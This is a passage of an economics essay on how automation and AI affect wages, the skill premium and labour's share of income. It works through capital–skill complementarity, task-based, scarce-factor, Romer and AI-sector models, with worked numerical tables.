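The premium rises by about 20 per cent. Unskilled workers gain too, though much less than skilled ones. The last two rows matter most for the choice of category, because the labour share rises under one definition and falls under the other.

Using American data for 1963 to 1992, Krusell and colleagues found that changes in observed input quantities could account for most of the movement in the skill premium. Ohanian and colleagues later extended the data to 2019. This was a demanding test because the relative price of equipment fell by 6.6 per cent a year after 1992, compared with 4.3 per cent before, and by 2019 the stock of equipment was more than eighty times its 1963 level.

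With elasticities estimated only on data up to 1992, the model predicted the rise in the premium until the early 2000s and its slower growth afterwards, but missed a pickup in the last few years. It did much worse on the labour share, predicting a rise from an average of 69 per cent to about 78 per cent by 2019, whereas the measured share fell. The model predicts a rise because, as the table shows, equipment grows so fast and complements skilled workers so strongly that they collect enough of the gain to raise labour's total share.

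Ohanian and colleagues then re-estimated the elasticities over the whole period and got 1.76 for unskilled labour and 0.76 for skilled labour. Equipment therefore still complemented skilled workers, but somewhat less than before. They suggest that technologies such as AI and machine learning may have begun to replace skilled work. This is possible, but the estimate is weak evidence for it, because their procedure fits the labour share as well as the premium, and weaker complementarity is the easiest way to stop the predicted share from rising. When they measured the labour share after subtracting depreciation, which removes most of its decline, the elasticity for skilled labour was 0.72, closer to the original estimate.

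The model's other elasticity is a larger problem. The model's structure requires unskilled workers to substitute for skilled workers as easily as they do for equipment, with an elasticity of 1.67. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues) reviews 729 estimates of substitution between the two kinds of worker. The average is 1.9, but after correcting for publication bias and measurement error, the paper puts the American figure at 0.6 to 0.9. If we replace 1.67 with values in that range, the effect of doubling the equipment ranges from a 4 per cent fall in the premium to an 8 per cent rise, instead of a 20 per cent rise. The comparison is rough, because many of the underlying studies have no equipment in their production functions. Still, the model's explanation of inequality depends on equipment replacing unskilled workers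 much more easily than skilled ones, and its good fit to the premium does not prove that equipment does so.

### Which tasks machines take

In all these models, a better machine is simply more capital. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo think this misdescribes automation. A robot that learns to pick boxes allows capital to do something that only people could do before, but it doesn't make existing conveyor belts or human pickers more productive. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they therefore start from the tasks that production requires. To make a shirt, for example, someone or something has to design it, spin the yarn, weave, dye, keep the accounts and sell the result.

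They arrange tasks in order along a line from $N-1$ to $N$, with the tasks where people have the greatest advantage over machines at the top. Capital does every task up to a point $I$, and labour does the rest. Automation moves $I$ up. The invention of new tasks for people moves $N$ up, and the oldest tasks drop out at the bottom. Labour's share is

$$s = \left[1 + \frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{R/A_K}{w/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}\right]^{-1},$$

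where $\Gamma$ is the share of tasks that labour does, adjusted for how productive labour and capital are in them. If σ is 1, this reduces to $s = N - I$, the fraction of the line that people still occupy.

In the CES model, labour's share can change only when the ratio of prices in the formula changes, and σ determines the direction. Automation changes $\Gamma$ instead, and lowers labour's share in an industry whatever the value of σ. Labour's share can therefore fall even if capital and labour are complements, which the cheap-capital explanation could not account for. Automation may also explain why estimates of σ disagree. If machines have been taking over tasks while becoming cheaper, a researcher who looks only at national totals will mistake the change in tasks for easy substitution. For this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo say that σ cannot be estimated from aggregate data.

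Automation has two opposing effects on wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of pickers' tasks to robots the *displacement effect*. But the warehouse's costs also fall, output grows, and demand for people in the remaining tasks rises, which they call the *productivity effect*. If automation cuts labour's share from 80 to 75 per cent, output has to grow by 6.7 per cent to keep workers' total income the same. Labour therefore gained when output rose to 110 and lost when it rose only to 103.

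The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the robot saves. If a picker costs $20 an hour and a robot does the same work for $5, the saving is large. If the robot costs $19, the picker loses her task and almost nobody gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo call inventions that save so little "so-so technologies" and think they threaten wages more than brilliant ones do. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced many people and is generally considered poor by customers. In the CES table, by contrast, wages rose whatever happened to capital's share, so an economist who models automation as better capital rules out a fall in wages from the start.

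New tasks have an opposing *reinstatement effect*, which raises both labour's share of income and the demand for labour. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and other machines helped to cut labour's share in American agriculture from 33 to 17 per cent. Meanwhile, industry was growing and creating work for machinists, engineers and clerks, and labour's share in industry rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

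Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement added 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35. They inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labour share, subtracting what changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain if σ were 0.8 and attributing the rest to changes in tasks. This is valid if markets are competitive and the labour share is measured correctly. If firms gained the power to charge higher markups, or if skilled people took more of their pay as profit, they would count this as displacement even if no tasks had been automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that their estimates correlate with separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries, so the whole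 pattern is unlikely to be an error of this kind.

The basic model has only one kind of labour, so a displaced picker can move into any new task. If the new tasks are engineering work that pickers cannot do, reinstatement may seem to offset displacement even as income moves from pickers to engineers. The labour share then reflects the pickers' loss only if economists count engineers as capital.

The accounting result also holds in two-factor models based on tasks. Automation lowers labour's share of income, so the return on capital must rise if the quantities of capital and labour stay fixed.

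### Founders and top researchers among the graduates

Splitting labour by skill doesn't give engineers and founders a category of their own, because studies of capital–skill complementarity sort workers by education. Machine-learning engineers and routine coders fall into one broad group and are assigned the same elasticity of substitution with equipment, 0.67. The supply of this group isn't inelastic either. In the data that Ohanian and colleagues use, the quantity of skilled labour has risen continuously since the early 1970s as more people went to college, so a shortage of graduates doesn't explain why top researchers are scarce.

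Averaging graduates' wages also hides changes at the top. Suppose 99 graduates earn 1 each and the hundredth, who runs a robotics company, earns 10. If her pay doubles and theirs does not change, the average graduate wage rises by 9 per cent. In a model with one skilled wage, this appears as a moderate gain for everyone with a degree. Something similar has happened in the United States. According to Benzell and colleagues, the average wage of the top 1 per cent rose from about 10 times that of the bottom 90 per cent in 1980 to about 20 times in 2008. In Ohanian and colleagues' data, the skill premium, indexed to 1 at the start of the series, rose from about 1.2 in 1992 to 1.5 in 2019. The periods and measures differ, but the education premium is too small and too widely shared to explain the doubling of the top 1 per cent's relative wage.

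These data only partly capture founders. Ohanian and colleagues include the hours of self-employed people when they measure the quantity of labour, but leave them out when they calculate wages. Their main measure of the labour share counts corporate profits as capital income, so a robotics founder who pays herself a small salary and keeps the rest as profit appears as both a modestly paid graduate and a prosperous owner of capital.

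Researchers appear in the data, but these models leave out their role in advancing automation. In Krusell and colleagues' model, equipment gets cheaper for reasons outside the model, and a robotics researcher is just another skilled worker who uses equipment. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* likewise assumes that automation follows an S-shaped path over time, regardless of how many researchers the economy has or what they earn.

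## A model with a scarce third factor

Suppose one engineer's warehouse layouts cut running costs by 10 per cent and another's cut them by 9. In a warehouse that costs $1 million a year to run, the better layout saves an extra $10,000 a year. But if software lets the first engineer adapt hers to a thousand such warehouses at almost no cost, the extra saving is $10 million a year, and few owners will want the second-best layout. Sherwin Rosen described this mechanism in his 1981 article *The Economics of Superstars*. When one person's work can cheaply serve a large market, small differences in ability become very large differences in income. Rosen expected better communications technology to spread the pattern to more occupations.

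His argument explains why incomes spread out within an occupation, but does little to explain the incomes of the pickers in the warehouses or the owners of the robots. *New World Order* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence, 2014) extended it to the whole economy. Digital technology makes cheap substitutes for many workers and cheap copies of capital, since a robot's software costs almost nothing to duplicate. Owners of ordinary capital therefore face the same kind of competition as ordinary workers. The scarce input is people who can create new products, services and business models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected these people to collect most of the gains, and called this "superstar-based technical change".

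One of their examples is Instagram, a photo-sharing company that fourteen people created and sold after a year and a half for nearly three-quarters of a billion dollars. Kodak, which had once employed 145,000 people, had gone bankrupt a few months before the sale. But people used Instagram partly because other people did, and the buyer got that network and would keep it even if all fourteen left. It is hard to tell how much of the price rewarded ideas and how much paid for the network as an asset.

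Benzell and Brynjolfsson turned the idea into a formal model in 2019 and called the scarce input "genius". In a 2021 version with Guillaume Saint-Jacques, they kept essentially the same equations but renamed the input "bottlenecks", or $B$. In *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2022), the three called it "architecture". The name was hard to settle because the model requires only that other inputs be poor substitutes for this one and that its supply barely grow.

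### The production function

The model first combines capital $K$ and ordinary labour $L$ into a bundle $T$, roughly "pickers with their robots". It then combines the bundle with $B$:

$$Y = \left[\beta_1^{1/\sigma}\,T^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \beta_2^{1/\sigma}\,(z_B B)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad T = A\,(z_K K)^{\alpha}(z_L L)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The $z$ terms are the productivities of the individual inputs, $A$ is the productivity of the whole bundle, and the $\beta$ terms are weights. The elasticity σ measures how easily the bundle replaces $B$, but in the two-factor models it measured how easily capital replaces labour. Markets are competitive, so each input earns its marginal product. Capital and labour combine in Cobb–Douglas form inside the bundle, so owners of capital always receive the fraction $\alpha$ of the bundle's income and workers receive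 the rest.

Better robots raise $z_K$, which makes the bundle larger. This has two effects on the bundle's income. There is more of it to sell, but each unit sells for less because the bundle has become more abundant relative to $B$. The price of a unit of the bundle is

$$p_T = \beta_1^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{Y}{T}\right)^{1/\sigma},$$

so the bundle's total income, $p_T T$, is proportional to $Y^{1/\sigma}\,T^{\,1-1/\sigma}$. Let $s_B$ be $B$'s share of all income. When the bundle grows by 1 per cent, output grows by $1-s_B$ per cent, because $1-s_B$ is the bundle's own share. The bundle's income therefore changes by

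$$\frac{1-s_B}{\sigma} + 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma} = 1 - \frac{s_B}{\sigma} \text{ per cent.}$$

This is negative whenever σ is smaller than $s_B$. The wage and the return on capital then fall together, because workers and owners of capital receive fixed fractions of the bundle's income and their numbers have not changed. No competitive two-factor model can produce this result.

If σ is below 1, the *shares* of ordinary workers and capital fall as robots improve, but their incomes may still rise because total output has grown. Their incomes fall only if σ is also below $s_B$.

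### Doubling the productivity of capital

In the economy with an income of 100, ordinary workers receive 40, skilled workers 40 and owners of capital 20. If skilled workers are $B$, their share of income, $s_B$, is 0.4, and capital receives a third of the 60 that goes to the bundle. Let σ be 1/3, which is close to the 0.33 in the published calibration and just below $s_B$.

Doubling the productivity of capital multiplies the bundle by $2^{1/3}$, or about 1.26. With σ at 1/3, the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is −2, so output grows by a factor of

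$$\left[0.6 \times 1.26^{-2} + 0.4\right]^{-1/2} = 0.778^{-1/2} \approx 1.134.$$

$B$'s share is now 0.4 divided by 0.778, or 51.4 per cent. Its income is 51.4 per cent of 113.4, or 58.3, an increase of 46 per cent. The remaining 55.1 goes to the bundle. Workers receive two-thirds of this and owners of capital one-third, so each group has lost about 8 per cent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a second doubling.

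| | Before | After one doubling | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | 40 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| Skilled workers ($B$) | 40 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| Owners of capital | 20 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| Total output | 100 | 113.4 | 125.2 |
| Labour share, $B$ counted as labour | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Labour share, $B$ counted as capital | 40% | 32% | 25% |

The second doubling adds less output than the first and costs ordinary workers more, because $s_B$ has risen further above σ. Output cannot exceed about 158 unless $B$ grows, however good the robots become. Benzell and Brynjolfsson offer this limit as a reason productivity grew slowly while computers improved fast.

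The result is very sensitive to σ. The same doubling has the following effects if $B$ starts with 40 per cent of income.

| σ | Output | Income of $B$ | Ordinary wages and capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | +13% | +46% | −8% |
| 1/2 | +14% | +30% | +3% |
| 2/3 | +14% | +23% | +9% |
| 1 | +15% | +15% | +15% |

Krusell and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.67 between equipment and college graduates. If that figure applied here, ordinary workers would gain from better robots. Benzell and colleagues defend a lower number, arguing that their $B$ is a much narrower group than graduates and that they measure payments to capital differently.

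The fall in the return on capital also depends on automation leaving $\alpha$ unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo think automation moves tasks from people to machines, which would raise capital's part of the bundle's income. If the first doubling also raised that part from a third to 40 per cent, and output grew by the same amount, owners of capital would receive 22.0, a gain of 10 per cent, while workers would receive 33.0, a loss of 17 per cent. The return on capital falls only if capital's part stays below about 36 per cent. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that technology can still raise interest rates if it favours capital over labour strongly enough. In their model, automation can therefore lower interest rates, but not every kind does.

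These effects occur before anyone builds more robots. If households save a constant fraction of their income, higher output leads to more saving and more robots, which enlarges the bundle and pushes the return on capital down further. If households instead require a certain return, they let some robots wear out without replacing them until the return recovers.

### What the third factor consists of

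Benzell and colleagues prefer to think of $B$ as the work of exceptional people, who find good ideas or manage businesses unusually well. In one version of the model, each firm has room for only one such leader, and anyone who doesn't get a position works as an ordinary labourer. Both the number of top positions and the amount of talent are then fixed. Training more gifted people would help only if they were better than the leaders they replaced.

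$B$ could also be an asset that a firm owns. A retailer that has spent ten years reorganising its warehouses around software has an asset its competitors cannot buy quickly. At the extreme, the supply of such assets is fixed, like land in a city. If people want only one social network, its owner can charge for access no matter how many programmers and servers a competitor has. Benzell and colleagues call this kind of asset "virtual real estate".

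In the model, either kind of $B$ has to be hard to expand. If firms could create more of it at a constant cost, perhaps by hiring consultants, savers would move money between robots and $B$ until both earned the same return. Automation raises the total that the two receive together, so the return on robots would then have to rise. In the economy of 100, 10 per cent more $B$ would raise ordinary wages and the return on capital by about 11 per cent and cut the pay of each unit of $B$ by 16 per cent. Benzell and colleagues suggest several reasons why $B$ is hard to increase. One is that firms use up the easiest opportunities first. Firms also spend money taking $B$ from each other without adding to the total, as Facebook did when it displaced Myspace.

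The two kinds of $B$ have the same immediate effect on a picker's wage, but savers can buy only one of them. If $B$ is a founder's talent, which nobody can buy, all saving goes into robots and other ordinary capital. But people can buy shares in a social network, and they bid up the share price as its profits grow. Some saving then pays for existing virtual real estate instead of new robots, and the return on robots is higher because there are fewer of them. Benzell and colleagues estimate that firms own about half of the increase in the value of $B$'s income since 1985, and they value this asset at $5 trillion to $10 trillion.

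A saver doesn't become a superstar by buying the asset, because its price already includes the expected profits. Benzell and Brynjolfsson cite evidence that average venture capital returns, after fees, have been similar to stock market returns.

Labour's measured share has fallen, but in this model automation would raise it if official statistics counted all of $B$'s income as pay. In the worked example, it would rise from 80 to 84 per cent. Because capital receives a third of the bundle's income, the measured share falls only if less than two-thirds of $B$'s income counts as pay. If half does, the share falls from 60 to about 58 per cent. The evidence on profits is therefore crucial to the model, since it can explain the observed fall only if a good part of $B$ consists of profits, shares or assets.

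### Measuring the third factor

No statistical agency publishes an income for $B$. Benzell and colleagues estimate it for American non-financial corporations by adding the pay of the highest earners to the income left over after paying ordinary workers, ordinary capital and taxes on production.

They identify the highest earners from samples of US tax returns from 1960 to 2008. Most wages roughly follow a *lognormal* distribution, which arises when many separate abilities multiply. For example, a car mechanic who becomes 25 per cent stronger and 25 per cent more dexterous gets about 56 per cent more done. The top of the distribution is closer to a *Pareto* distribution, in which the same pattern of inequality repeats at every level. In 2008 the top 25 per cent of workers earned more than half of all labour income, the top 2.5 per cent earned over a fifth, and the top 0.25 per cent earned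 over 7 per cent.

Benzell and colleagues assume that each worker draws one possible wage from each distribution and takes the job that pays more. They estimate both distributions for each year. The combination fits better than a lognormal alone in every year. The proportion of workers in the Pareto part rose from just under 2 per cent in 1960 to about 3 per cent by 1980 and has stayed roughly there since, so they count the top 3 per cent of earners as suppliers of $B$.

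The Pareto fit is a weak basis for the 3 per cent cut-off. In a Pareto distribution with exponent $a$, the income needed to enter a group one-tenth the size is $10^{1/a}$ times as high. The estimated exponent for 2008 is about 6, which gives a factor of 1.5. In the same tax data, a worker needed $260,000 to be in the top 1 per cent, $860,000 for the top 0.1 per cent and $3.7 million for the top 0.01 per cent. These thresholds rise by factors of 3.3 and 4.3, which implies exponents between 1.5 and 2. The top of the distribution does look like a Pareto, but one with a much lower exponent than estimated. The 3 per cent is better treated as a convention, and Benzell and colleagues report that other cut-offs produce similar trends.

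The group also consists of high earners in any occupation, so it may include a surgeon, a hedge-fund manager and a famous footballer but exclude a university researcher whose algorithm runs in many warehouses.

The second component, the leftover income, includes profits that another study attributes to the work of business owners. In total, $B$'s share of the sector's income rises from 6.7 per cent in 1984 to 31.4 per cent in 2006. About half of the increase comes from top pay and half from income that firms keep. The choice of dates makes the increase look larger, because the 1984 figure is the lowest in the series and the housing boom contributed to the 2006 figure. When business buildings gain value, as they did by 11 per cent in 2005, the method subtracts the gain from the cost of capital, which leaves more income to assign to $B$. The detailed estimates stop in 2012, before generative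 AI.

Benzell and colleagues then choose σ to match this trend. In the model, $B$'s share is proportional to $(Y/z_B B)^{1/\sigma-1}$. When σ is about 1/3, the exponent is 2, so the share quadruples if output doubles and $B$ does not grow. Starting from a share of about 6 per cent in 1985, the formula comes reasonably close to the measured rise. A fuller simulation, in which the productivity of capital grows by 3.5 per cent a year from 1985, reproduces the falling shares of ordinary labour and capital well but net investment less well.

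This calibration assumes that the effective amount of $B$ did not grow for nearly thirty years. If it had grown half as fast as output, the same fourfold rise in its share would imply a σ of about 0.2. The share data cannot separate how scarce $B$ became from how hard it is to replace, so 0.33 is the value of σ that fits the data under one set of assumptions rather than an independent estimate.

In the model, better capital lowers wages only if $B$'s share exceeds σ, and the measured peak share of 31.4 per cent is slightly below the σ of 33 per cent. If we leave out taxes on production, which take 8 or 9 per cent of the sector's income, the peak share rises to about 34 per cent, and the two effects on wages almost exactly cancel. In 1984, when the share was 6.7 per cent, a 1 per cent larger bundle would have raised ordinary incomes by about 0.8 per cent. The estimates therefore suggest that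 ordinary workers' gains from better machines gradually disappeared, which fits stagnant wages, but they do not show a period in which better machines clearly lowered wages.

Some published predictions assume a larger share than this. Benzell and colleagues calculate that making ordinary workers 10 per cent more productive, for example through training, would raise output by 3.6 per cent but lower those workers' wages by 2.7 per cent. With σ at 0.33, these figures imply that $B$ receives about 45 per cent of income, well above the measured peak.

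There is some more direct evidence that scarce talent matters. Benzell and colleagues cite a study of American start-ups that applied for H-1B visas to hire skilled foreign workers. The government allocates these visas by lottery, and firms that gained roughly one extra worker through it were 23 per cent more likely to list on the stock market within five years. Since the lottery is random, the firms' own quality doesn't explain the difference. Benzell and colleagues also find that chief executives earn more in industries and firms that use more information technology, but accept that they cannot rule out reverse causation. We cannot infer σ for the whole economy from either result.

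### Whether the leftover income belongs to a scarce factor

*Accounting for Factorless Income* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2018) considers three explanations for the income that remains after subtracting pay and the estimated cost of capital. This income could be pure profit, for instance from monopoly. It could be a return on capital that statisticians don't measure, such as a firm's methods of organisation. Or the estimated cost of capital could be wrong, in which case the income belongs to owners of ordinary capital.

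They favour the third explanation. The usual method calculates the cost of capital from bond yields, and an error in that cost produces leftover income. Suppose an economy with an income of 100 has capital worth 200, of which 5 per cent wears out each year, and investors require a return of 5 per cent. Capital costs 20 a year. If bond yields then fall to 2 per cent but investors in robots still require 5 per cent, the method puts the cost at 14. The other 6 now appears to go to neither labour nor capital, although production has not changed.

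Karabarbounis and Neiman find that calculated profits have a strong negative correlation with real interest rates, as such an error would produce, and that profits measured this way were higher in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years. The earlier peak is hard to reconcile with a theory in which digital technology made $B$ scarce, because most of the digital technology came later. Unmeasured capital could plausibly account for the leftover income of recent decades, but to explain the 1960s it would have to have made up more than half of the capital stock, which they doubt.

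Benzell and colleagues reply that other measures of the leftover income, based on accounting profits, on markups and on a constant real interest rate, have also risen since the 1980s. The constant-rate measure is their best answer, because falling bond yields cannot affect it. To the objection that the method makes factor shares implausibly volatile, they respond that $B$'s share should fluctuate as technology changes, so critics who assume stability are assuming what they need to show. They also find it implausible that the gap between borrowing costs and the return on capital widened during decades of financial liberalisation. This reply is weaker, because investors may demand a larger premium for risk even when borrowing is easy, and other economists' estimates of the return on productive capital did not fall with bond yields.

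Benzell and colleagues also point to rising markups, which suggest that the leftover income is more than an error in the cost of capital but are equally good evidence of monopoly. They reply that payments to a scarce input look just like a markup in the data, and that the difference between profit and a return on unmeasured assets may be semantic. That is true for the accounts, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If a robot maker charges high prices because it has bought its competitors, breaking it up could raise wages even if no one became more talented. If it charges them because only its engineers can make the robots work, breaking it up would not create any more of those engineers.

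Even if the leftover income did belong to a scarce input, much of it would go to shareholders, so the figure of 31.4 per cent is not an estimate of what skilled knowledge workers earn. If we counted only top pay and left out the leftover income, $B$'s share would have risen by about 12 points instead of 25, to somewhere below 20 per cent, and better capital would lower wages only if σ were also below 0.2. The model would also no longer explain why the labour share fell, because statisticians record most top pay as labour income.

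### Interest rates since 2021

The fall in interest rates was the main reason for preferring this model to one with two factors. In November 2021, Benzell and colleagues judged from bond markets that real rates would stay low well into the future. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was below zero then, but by 2 December 2026 it had risen to 2.91 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and the nominal yield was 5.07 per cent.

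Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September was in real yields, measured with inflation-protected bonds, so higher inflation does not explain this year's increase. In three models of bond yields compared by the housing economist Tom Lawler, much of the year's rise comes from higher expected short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Those higher expected rates could reflect expectations about the central bank as well as about the return on capital, so yields are no better a proxy for that return now than when they were low.

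In this model, interest rates could rise because people save less, because automation now shifts more tasks to capital, or because $B$ has become less scarce, perhaps as AI takes over some of what exceptional people do. But a two-factor model, in which automation raises the return on capital, can account for higher rates more simply. An economist who wants a third factor in a model of the late 2020s therefore needs a reason other than low interest rates.

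Wages and top incomes could help distinguish the explanations. If $B$ has become more plentiful, ordinary wages should rise along with interest rates, and $B$'s share of income should fall. If machines are taking over more tasks, the return on capital could rise while ordinary wages fall.

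## Models in which engineers and researchers build the technology

Engineers and researchers, however many there are, make the technology that changes everyone else's pay. A model that includes this work must also specify who pays for it and where the money comes from.

### Paying for ideas

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a growth model with four inputs: physical capital, ordinary labour, human capital and the stock of designs for new goods. He measured labour by counting people and human capital by their education and training. Skilled people can work in production or in research. Research uses only skilled people and existing designs, and it adds new designs at the rate

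$$\dot{A} = \delta H_A A,$$

where $A$ is the number of designs, $H_A$ is the human capital in research and $\delta$ is its productivity. Existing designs appear in the equation because researchers learn from them. An engineer today produces more than an equally educated engineer a century ago because she can start from a century of solved problems.

Romer separated skill from designs because only designs are *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. Skill is rival because a skilled person can work in only one place at a time.

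A nonrival input cannot earn its marginal product in a competitive market. In Romer's example, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a hard disk, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 disks a year. To double output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. When doubling the factories and workers is enough to double output, paying them their marginal products uses up all the revenue. If the disks sold for only what it costs to make one more, the firm could cover the factory workers' wages and the interest on its factory, but would have nothing left to pay the engineers.

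The firm therefore has to charge more than the cost of production. In Romer's model, a patent allows it to do so. Suppose a firm pays engineers $1 million to design a new robot gripper. Each gripper costs $100 a year to supply, and the firm rents out 1,000 of them at $150. Its profit is $50,000 a year, a return of 5 per cent on the design. If competitors could copy the gripper, the rent would fall to $100 and the firm would never recover the $1 million. Firms bid for designs until the yearly profit $\pi$ only just covers the interest on the design's price $P_A$:

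$$\pi = rP_A.$$

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a design that earns $50,000 a year is worth $1 million. An engineer who produces one such design every five years earns $200,000 a year. Her salary counts as labour income and the firm's $50,000 annual profit counts as capital income, although the firm pays the salary only because it expects the profit.

Researchers in this model earn less than their work adds to output, partly because a patent holder cannot charge later inventors for what they learn from the design. The patent holder's high price also limits how many people use the design. When the price is 1.5 times the cost, the firm collects only two-thirds of what the design adds to the output of a given stock of capital. Researchers can still earn economic rent, because their pay can be more than it takes to keep them in research but less than what they add to output.

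Romer's model also gives a reason to keep researchers separate from machines. A subsidy for machines makes designs more valuable, but it also makes skilled people more productive in factories. In Romer's equations the two effects cancel, so nobody moves into research and growth doesn't speed up. A subsidy for employing researchers does raise growth. Romer warns that the exact cancellation depends on his choice of equations, but the two subsidies would be indistinguishable in a model that counted researchers as capital.

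However, his model cannot explain why an invention might harm anyone. Every new good makes both skilled and ordinary workers more productive, and ordinary labour always receives the same share of final-goods output, so pickers' wages grow as fast as engineers'.

### A sector that makes AI

In Jackson and Kanik's model, engineers build AI that replaces some workers. One sector makes AI, and another uses it to make final goods for consumers. The model has three types of worker. *Substitutable* workers ($S$), such as routine coders, compete with AI in the final-goods sector but can also help to make it, for example by checking its output. *Complementary* workers ($C$) are the engineers needed to build AI, and they can also work in the final-goods sector. *Final-goods* workers ($F$), such as nurses, use AI but do not help to make it.

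The two sectors have the production functions

$$Y_a = A\,(L_a^S)^{1-\alpha}(L_a^C)^{\alpha},$$

$$Y_f = A_f\,[L_f^S + X]^{\beta_S}(L_f^C)^{\beta_C}(L_f^F)^{\beta_F}.$$

Here $Y_a$ is the output of AI and $Y_f$ is the output of final goods. $L_a^C$ is the number of complementary workers who make AI, $L_f^C$ is the number who make final goods, and so on. $A$ is productivity in making AI, $A_f$ is productivity in making final goods, and $\alpha$ is the complementary workers' share in AI production. The three $\beta$ exponents sum to 1. The final-goods sector uses $X$ units of AI, which the equation adds to the number of substitutable workers, so one unit of AI does the work of one such worker.

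Firms make no AI until $A$ reaches a threshold $A^*$. As $A$ rises further, workers move gradually into the AI sector. At a second threshold, $A^{**}$, no substitutable workers remain in final goods. If $L^S$ and $L^C$ are the total numbers of substitutable and complementary workers, the thresholds are

$$A^* = \frac{1}{\Phi}\left(\frac{L^S}{L^C}\cdot\frac{\beta_C}{\beta_S}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad A^{**} = \frac{1}{\Phi}\left(\frac{L^S}{L^C}\cdot\frac{\alpha\beta_S+\beta_C}{(1-\alpha)\beta_S}\right)^{\alpha},$$

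where $\Phi = \alpha^{\alpha}(1-\alpha)^{1-\alpha}$ depends only on $\alpha$. Both thresholds are higher when engineers are rare, because expensive engineers make AI expensive. With equal numbers of all three kinds of worker, equal $\beta$ exponents and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the transition begins when $A$ is 2 and ends when it is about 3.46.

### Why the engineers pull ahead

During the transition, firms that make final goods use both coders and AI. Since the two are interchangeable, they must cost the same, so the price of AI, $p_a$, equals the substitutable wage $w_S$. Competition also keeps the price of AI equal to its cost of production, which depends on the wages of the people who make it:

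$$p_a = \frac{w_S^{1-\alpha}\,w_C^{\alpha}}{A\Phi}.$$

Replacing $p_a$ with $w_S$ and rearranging gives

$$\frac{w_C}{w_S} = (A\Phi)^{1/\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the productivity of AI quadruples the ratio of engineers' wages to coders' wages. If wages stayed the same, the doubling would halve the cost of AI. AI firms would then expand and bid engineers away from other work, while coders would have to accept lower wages to compete with cheaper AI. Wages would adjust until AI again cost as much as a coder. Because engineers account for only half the cost of AI, their wage relative to coders' has to rise fourfold to offset the halving.

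But the transition may end before AI's productivity doubles. In the example, the ratio rises from 1 to 3 during the transition. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, productivity can double during the transition only if $\beta_S$ is at least twice $\beta_C$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the ratio more sensitive to $A$ but shortens the transition. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, a doubling would multiply the ratio by 16, but in the same economy the transition would end after the ratio had risen by two-thirds.

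The number of workers of each kind does not appear in the formula. If a government retrains coders as engineers, the larger supply of engineers makes AI cheaper to build, and cheaper AI reduces the remaining coders' pay enough to keep the wage ratio the same. More people earn the higher wage, but the gap doesn't narrow. In the model of Benzell and colleagues, by contrast, increasing the supply of the scarce factor narrows the gap.

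Jackson and Kanik show that this result doesn't depend on the Cobb–Douglas form. It does require AI to be a perfect substitute for coders, since otherwise the price of AI and the coder's wage could diverge. The result holds even if the AI sector is small, because a coder in any industry competes with AI at its market price.

### Three wages and GDP

The table shows the example economy, with GDP before AI set to 100. The rows for workers show each group's total income. Each group has the same, fixed number of workers, so wages move in proportion to these totals.

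| Productivity of AI ($A$) | 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable workers | 33.3 | 23.1 | 18.3 | 23.1 |
| Complementary workers | 33.3 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 69.3 |
| Final-goods workers | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| GDP | 100 | 104.0 | 110.1 | 138.7 |
| Labour share, complementary workers counted as labour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labour share, complementary workers counted as capital | 67% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

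During the transition, engineers' wages grow faster than GDP, nurses' wages grow at the same rate as GDP, and coders' wages fall. After it ends, all three grow at the same rate as GDP, but AI must then become six times more productive before coders earn as much as they did without AI.

GDP also grows slowly at first. A 1 per cent improvement in $A$ raises GDP by 1 per cent multiplied by AI's share of GDP, which is close to zero when adoption begins. As $A$ rises from 2 to 2.83, coders lose 31 per cent of their wages while GDP grows by only 4 per cent. The engineers' gains still exceed the coders' losses, so a tax on engineers could compensate the coders and leave both groups better off.

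If the engineers could work only in final goods, their wage would grow in line with GDP, as the nurses' does. The difference between 55.0 and 36.7 therefore comes entirely from their role in building AI. Everyone in this economy is a worker, so the usual labour share stays at 100 per cent and does not reflect this difference. Counting the engineers as capital makes the shift visible, but it also suggests that owners of machines gained, when this economy has no such owners.

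*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as a stock of capital instead of something workers make. At a given level of output, more AI allows firms to use less labour and less physical capital. But where AI complements both inputs overall, a larger stock raises the real wage and the return on physical capital. Some workers can still lose heavily, even though this prediction sounds much more favourable to workers. In the table, the average wage rises by 10 per cent during the transition while coders lose 45 per cent.

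### A single AI producer

If one company makes all the AI, it can charge more than the cost of production. Let $\mu$ be the price divided by the cost. In a version of the model without final-goods workers, the wage ratio becomes

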